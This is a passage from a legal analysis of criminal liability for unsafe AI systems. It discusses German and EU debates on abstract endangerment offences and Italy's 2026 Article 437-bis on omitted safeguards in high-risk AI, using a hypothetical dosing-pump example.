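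Civil liability is a weaker substitute. EU product-liability law now expressly treats software as a product, which helps people injured by defective systems. But compensation requires an injury and, as Ibold notes, depends on the victim taking action. Ibold also counted on a proposed EU directive that would have made it easier for victims of AI to prove their claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025.

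The last-resort principle also concerns what society would lose by creating the offence. Sachoulidou doubts that the offence would encourage innovation and fears that it might stall the development of systems that improve by learning. A cautious manufacturer could avoid prosecution by freezing its pump's software at release. This would protect patients from anything harmful the pump might have learned, but they would also miss any improvement in its dosing.

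Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez (2024), in *Discussion Paper on Criminal Liability Related to AI systems*, share this worry and suggest that states consider specific exemptions before creating new offences. One of their examples of a socially acceptable risk is a useful chatbot that gives a false and possibly defamatory answer once in 10,000 uses. But they argue that an AI system's unpredictability creates a duty of care and is no excuse, just as a zoo manager who lets a tiger out of its cage cannot plead that tigers are uncontrollable. They suggest limiting liability to people who fall below the state of the art or fail to take reasonable measures against the risks.

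With that limit, the offence would mostly deter releases that the law already forbids. Some careful developers might still hold back if they could not tell which releases it covered, so the strength of the innovation argument depends largely on how precise the statute is. Both sides are predicting how firms would react without data from an offence of this kind.

### Ibold's alternatives

Ibold thinks the constitution would allow the general endangerment offence, so she treats it as a question of policy. She grants that it would make punishment more likely, mainly by easing the problem of causation. But she argues that it would not encourage producers to take more care than the law requires, or to release fewer risky products. In her view, only liability without fault, which she has ruled out, might do that.

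Her main objection is that the offence would not fit the AI Act's risk-based approach, because it would punish the release of any AI system, however small the risk. She does not think narrowing the offence would solve the problem. Making it a suitability offence, which is how she reads Hilgendorf's proposal, would exclude few cases, because an AI product's capacity to cause harm is usually easy to prove. Making a later death or injury a condition of punishment would bring back the conflict with the guilt principle.

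She finds support in a 2021 study by Lohmann, who considered an offence that would apply only to systems that keep learning after release, and only if damage to life, body, property or honour resulted. Lohmann rejected it because civil law and the existing harm offences could protect the same interests. Ibold likewise concludes that there is no compelling need for a general offence.

She prefers penalties for breaches of the AI Act itself. These would also be abstract endangerment offences, but they would follow the Act's levels of risk. She thinks most should carry only administrative fines, with criminal punishment at most for the practices that the Act prohibits outright, such as manipulating people, exploiting their vulnerabilities or scoring their social behaviour. The manager in the hospital example would then face no criminal charge for the release, since a pump without a maximum dose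 is not a prohibited practice.

Ibold would also direct the fines at companies. Under EU competition law, an authority need only establish that someone acting for the company broke the rules, without identifying that person, and the company is not excused if its staff ignored internal instructions. German law normally requires misconduct by someone in a leading position before a company can be fined, and the AI Act leaves this question to national law. Ibold thinks the EU should have adopted the competition-law model for AI. The AIDP similarly recommends corporate liability that does not depend on convicting an individual. According to Picotti, this liability should still require proof that the company was badly organised.

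This deals with the problem of many hands better than an offence for individual managers does. Ibold's case against criminal penalties is strong against an offence covering all AI products, but weaker against one limited to dangerous breaches in high-risk AI systems, which would respect the Act's levels of risk. She favours using only fines for those breaches because the EU does not want to hinder AI unduly. A national legislature could give more weight to safety, as Italy's did in 2026 when it chose a criminal offence.

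### Who should legislate?

National parliaments would be the obvious bodies to create a new offence, because it might affect general rules of criminal law that differ between EU countries. Sachoulidou objects that most member states do not produce AI systems and will probably lack the expertise to define the crime. Borrowing the safety duties in the AI Act would partly solve this, but parliaments would still need technical advice to decide which breaches are dangerous enough to punish.

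The EU could instead require all its members to create the offence, but its powers are limited. The AI Act could not create the offence itself, because the EU may harmonise criminal law only through directives. Article 83 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union gives it two ways to do so. The first covers a list of particularly serious cross-border crimes, such as terrorism and human trafficking. Releasing an unsafe AI system is not on the list, and the member states would have to agree unanimously to add it.

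The second route allows criminal-law rules where they are essential for carrying out an EU policy in an area the EU has already harmonised. Sachoulidou favours a cautious reading, which requires a serious enforcement failure that only the threat of punishment can cure. In 2024 she thought it too early to claim such a failure for most AI systems, with autonomous vehicles as a possible exception. The AI Act has since made it easier to show that the area is harmonised, but the need for punishment will remain hard to show until authorities have tried the Act's fines and found them inadequate.

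Separate national laws would create a practical difficulty when a firm in one country releases a system that people use in another, because states often help with each other's criminal investigations only if the conduct is a crime in both. This is one reason the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states larger than the EU and separate from it, is involved. Its committee on crime problems was assigned to draft a legal instrument on AI and criminal liability, which Gless and Peralta Gutiérrez expected by the end of 2025.

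Independent experts wrote the paper for the committee's meeting in November 2024, and it offers options instead of a draft offence. States could punish people who design, train or deploy AI in breach of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI, or who supply systems that national or European law prohibits. They could focus on high-risk systems and the most serious crimes. They could also pass no new criminal law if existing law protects human rights effectively and ensures accountability for the harm that AI causes.

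## What did Italy enact in 2026, and is it an abstract endangerment offence?

Article 437-bis of the Italian Criminal Code is a concrete endangerment offence. It punishes people who leave safeguards out of high-risk AI systems, or who tamper with such systems, but only if this actually endangers someone's life or safety or the security of the State. A manager who released an unsafe system would not be guilty if it never endangered anyone or the security of the State.

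### How the offence came about

Parliament set the main limits and left the government to write the offence. The Italian constitution allows this if Parliament lays down guiding criteria, which it did for AI in Law 132 of 23 September 2025 (Gazzetta Ufficiale, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, 2025). Article 24(5)(b) called for separate offences of failing to adopt safety measures in AI systems. These offences had to require a concrete danger, but could cover negligence as well as intent.

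Criminal lawyers were criticising the delegation by December 2025. Picotti (2025), in *I contenuti penali della legge sull'intelligenza artificiale*, expected it to produce new offences without clear guiding criteria. This concern had some basis, because the government still had to decide how serious the negligence must be. Maiello (2025) had doubts about some of the techniques the government might use to define the crimes, and asked whether widespread use of AI in healthcare would lead to more defensive medicine, in which doctors choose treatments to protect themselves from liability.

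The Council of Ministers approved a first draft in June 2026, sent it to Parliament for an opinion, and approved the final version on 4 August. That version became Legislative Decree 160 of 9 September 2026, as NT+ Diritto's *Intelligenza artificiale, dal 30 settembre nuove regole su responsabilità e riconoscimento facciale* (2026) reports. The official gazette published it on 15 September, and it came into force on 30 September.

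### Who can commit it, and how

The government's report to Parliament explaining the June draft appears in the Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026). The first paragraph of the article deals with omissions and applies to anyone involved in designing, training, producing, marketing or professionally using a high-risk AI system who fails to adopt suitable technical safeguards or human oversight. The government wanted the list to reach everyone with safety duties under the AI Act, including importers, distributors and professional users. Hilgendorf's proposal covers only manufacturers.

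In a submission to Parliament, *Dlgs di adeguamento della normativa nazionale alle disposizioni dell'AI Act* (2026), Meta objected to the word "anyone" in the draft. The AI Act gives each operator duties that match its role, but under the draft several companies in one group might face charges for the same omission even if only one of them controlled the safeguard.

According to Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, the final version has a separate rule for professional users who intentionally omit human oversight, though she mentions no penalty for it. If that rule replaces the general one for those users, a doctor who carelessly failed to supervise a system would not be liable for that failure under Article 437-bis. That would partly answer Maiello's question about defensive medicine.

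Rinaldini explains that Article 6 of the AI Act defines two groups of high-risk systems. The first is products, or safety components of products, that fall under certain EU product laws and need an independent conformity assessment. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, such as biometrics, critical infrastructure, recruitment and law enforcement, unless they pose no significant risk. The painkiller-dosing system would probably belong to the first group, as a medical device. A company's AI system for sorting job applications may also be high-risk, but it is hard to see how it would endanger anybody's life.

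The second paragraph punishes people who tamper with a high-risk system. The government wanted to cover outsiders who have no lawful control over the system, and thought it would be illogical to punish the omission but not manipulation, which is more serious. Meta complained that neither the decree nor the AI Act defines "alteration", so the word could include routine software updates. The government's explanation suggests that the offence should not cover ordinary updates by the provider, but a definition would have made this clear.

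### Danger, intent and punishment

The penalty depends on what the conduct endangered. In the June draft, danger to public safety carried the same heavier sentence as danger to the State. According to NT+ Diritto, the published decree reserves the heavier sentence for danger to the State. Domani's *Ecco nuovo reato in materia di "addestramento" dei sistemi di Ia*, a commentary of 2 October 2026, also puts public safety in the lower range for omissions. The government therefore seems to have moved public safety to the lower range before publishing the decree.

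| Conduct | Danger to an individual's life or safety | Danger to public safety | Danger to State security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitting safeguards or oversight | 1 to 5 years | 1 to 5 years (draft: 2 to 8) | 2 to 8 years |
| Tampering | 2 to 6 years | 2 to 6 years (draft: 3 to 10) | 3 to 10 years |

Both forms require intent, but it is less clear what the accused must have intended. The government describes the danger as something on which punishment depends. Read literally, that could make the danger an objective condition of punishability, like the later injury in Hilgendorf's proposal, in which case the manager would only need to know that the safeguard was missing. Rinaldini treats the danger as part of the offence. On her reading, the manager would normally also have to foresee the danger and accept it, which few managers do.

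Grossly negligent omissions are also punishable. The government excluded ordinary negligence on grounds of proportionality. It did not want every departure from a technical standard to be a crime, because AI changes quickly and national, European and international standards exist side by side. It modelled this limit on a 2017 reform of medical liability.

Rinaldini worries that courts might still interpret gross negligence so broadly that people become liable without real fault. She says the sentence for gross negligence is a sixth to a third lower than for intent. A manager who endangered one patient could therefore face about four years in prison. German law reduces the maximum far more for drivers who endanger traffic negligently.

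### What the company faces

A company can be liable alongside its managers under Legislative Decree 231 of 2001, Italy's general law on corporate liability for crimes. Article 25-vicies, which the 2026 decree added to that law, sets a fine of 600 to 1,000 units for an offence under Article 437-bis. At the long-standing value of €258 to €1,549 per unit, the fine is between €154,800 and about €1.55 million. The court bases the number of units mainly on the seriousness of the offence, and the value of each unit on the company's finances.

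The AI Act's fines for breaching the high-risk duties can be much larger, up to €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion. A large company may therefore worry less about the fine under Decree 231 than about the decree's other sanctions. A court can suspend or revoke the company's licences, bar it from public contracts and subsidies, or ban it from advertising. The government left out a total ban on doing business because it considered that disproportionate.

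The company is liable only if its managers or staff committed the offence in its interest or to its advantage. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto*, a November 2026 commentary, suggests this could include saving money on safety checks or staff, or getting a product to market sooner. A formal breach of the AI Act or an isolated algorithmic error would not be enough.

Corporate liability also eases the problem of many hands. Rinaldini points out that under Article 8 of Decree 231, a company can be liable even if nobody identifies the individual offender. The prosecutor must still prove that somebody committed the offence, which includes proving the omission and the danger.

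### Why the government required a concrete danger

The simplest reason is that Parliament had told the government to do so. The government also argued that criminal penalties should support the AI Act's rules where the most important interests are at stake, such as life, public safety and the security of the State. According to Rinaldini, the technical analysis attached to the decree refers to the principles of legality, definiteness, offensiveness and proportionality. She approves of the result because it does not automatically make an organisational or technical shortcoming a crime.

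The government placed the new article directly after Article 437 of the Criminal Code, which punishes people who intentionally remove or fail to install equipment for preventing workplace accidents, and said the two offences had a similar structure. But the text of Article 437 does not require anyone to have been in danger, so an AI offence on exactly the same pattern would have been much closer to the abstract endangerment offences that Sachoulidou and Consulich have in mind.

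Article 437-bis is not a suitability offence either. The word "suitable" in it describes the safeguards that the accused should have adopted. A court must still find that the absence of those safeguards led to an actual danger, and evidence that the system was capable of causing harm would not be enough.

### The dosing system under Italian law

Suppose the manager who approved the painkiller system worked in Italy, and the system was high-risk. If it gives a patient a fatal dose, the prosecutor can charge him with negligent homicide and may also be able to charge him under Article 437-bis. The second charge requires proof that the missing dose limit endangered the patient, but not that it caused the death. This helps the prosecutor if the patient was already dying and doctors disagree about the cause of death.

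If a nurse stops the pump in time, Article 437-bis may be the more useful charge. Italian courts need not apply the German near-accident test, but they will also have to decide whether the patient was really in danger. That may depend on whether the nurse was there by chance or to check every dose. A routine check would not by itself clear the manager, because omitting either the technical safeguards or the human oversight can be enough for the offence.

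If the system runs for a year without proposing a dangerous dose, the manager is very unlikely to be guilty. The prosecutor could argue that every patient connected to the pump was in danger because the dose had no upper limit. But that would come close to treating the missing safeguard as proof of the danger, and the article makes them separate requirements.

### Does the causation problem return?

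The Italian offence requires proof of causation, though in a milder form than homicide does. The prosecutor must link the omission to a danger, which includes showing that the missing safeguard would have prevented it. An abstract endangerment offence would not require the prosecutor to prove either point.

How hard this is depends on the safeguard. A fixed maximum dose works outside the part of the system that learns. If the pump's records show that it prepared ten times the permitted amount, the prosecutor doesn't have to reconstruct how the system arrived at that dose to say that a limit would have blocked it. But if the alleged omission is poor training data or too little testing, experts would have to say how a better-trained system would have behaved in the same situation. That is about equally hard whether the patient survives or dies.

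The same decree gives more help to people who claim compensation. They can ask the court for technical documents, and the court can presume that a breach of the AI Act caused the damage. The government justified these rules on the grounds that AI systems are opaque and that the provider knows much more than the victim. Prosecutors face the same difficulties, but a presumption of causation in a criminal trial would conflict with the guilt principle, as Sachoulidou argues.

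### General-purpose models

Article 437-bis covers only high-risk AI systems, so it leaves out most general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which the AI Act regulates separately. A developer that releases such a model without adequate safeguards does not commit the offence merely because the model is powerful. The article covers the model only when it forms part of a high-risk system, for example if a hospital supplier builds it into a dosing pump.

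Meta argued that a developer cannot foresee every harmful use of a general-purpose system and should not be held responsible when a user deliberately misuses it. This objection applies to fewer cases than Meta's wording suggests, because the offence covers only high-risk systems. But because of that limit, the offence would probably not cover the developer of a general-purpose chatbot that gave someone workable instructions for an attack, even if this seriously endangered public safety.

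### An offence ahead of its safety duties

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Most were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to Meta. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal for the delay set a later final date, 2 August 2028, for AI in products such as medical devices, so some duties on the dosing system may not start until then.

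This makes it uncertain how far the Italian offence applies today. In the draft wording that Meta quotes, the accused must have omitted the safety measures "previste", meaning those that rules provide for, in the design, training, production, marketing or use of the system. The defence could argue that no such measures exist until the AI Act's duties apply, especially since Law 132 adds no obligations to those in the Act. A prosecutor could reply that other rules already require safeguards. That reply is fairly strong for a dosing pump, because medical-device law applies to it, but weaker for software that no other safety law covers.

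Courts could instead decide for themselves which measures were suitable. This is Meta's main complaint, because the draft referred to no technical standards and gave companies no safe harbour, so judges would set the standard after the event. Meta has an obvious interest in weaker rules. It also overstates the penalty for omissions as three to ten years, a range that the draft reserved for the most serious tampering. But critics of "sufficient safeguards" make the same objection about vagueness, and requiring a concrete danger does not resolve it.

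Meta proposed punishing an omission only if it breached a duty that the AI Act specifically imposed on the accused. That would have made the offence clearer, but of little or no use until those duties began to apply.

### First reactions and other countries

Domani describes Article 437-bis as the first general criminal provision on the safety of high-risk AI systems. The offence has been in force for about two months, and the early commentary mentions no prosecutions.

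Italy may be the only European country where this kind of omission is punishable by prison. Meta told Parliament in July 2026 that Denmark was the only other EU country with criminal provisions in its legislation implementing the AI Act, and that Denmark's provided only for fines. If so, neither Germany nor Spain had enacted a comparable offence by then, though criminal lawyers in both countries had been discussing the question for years.
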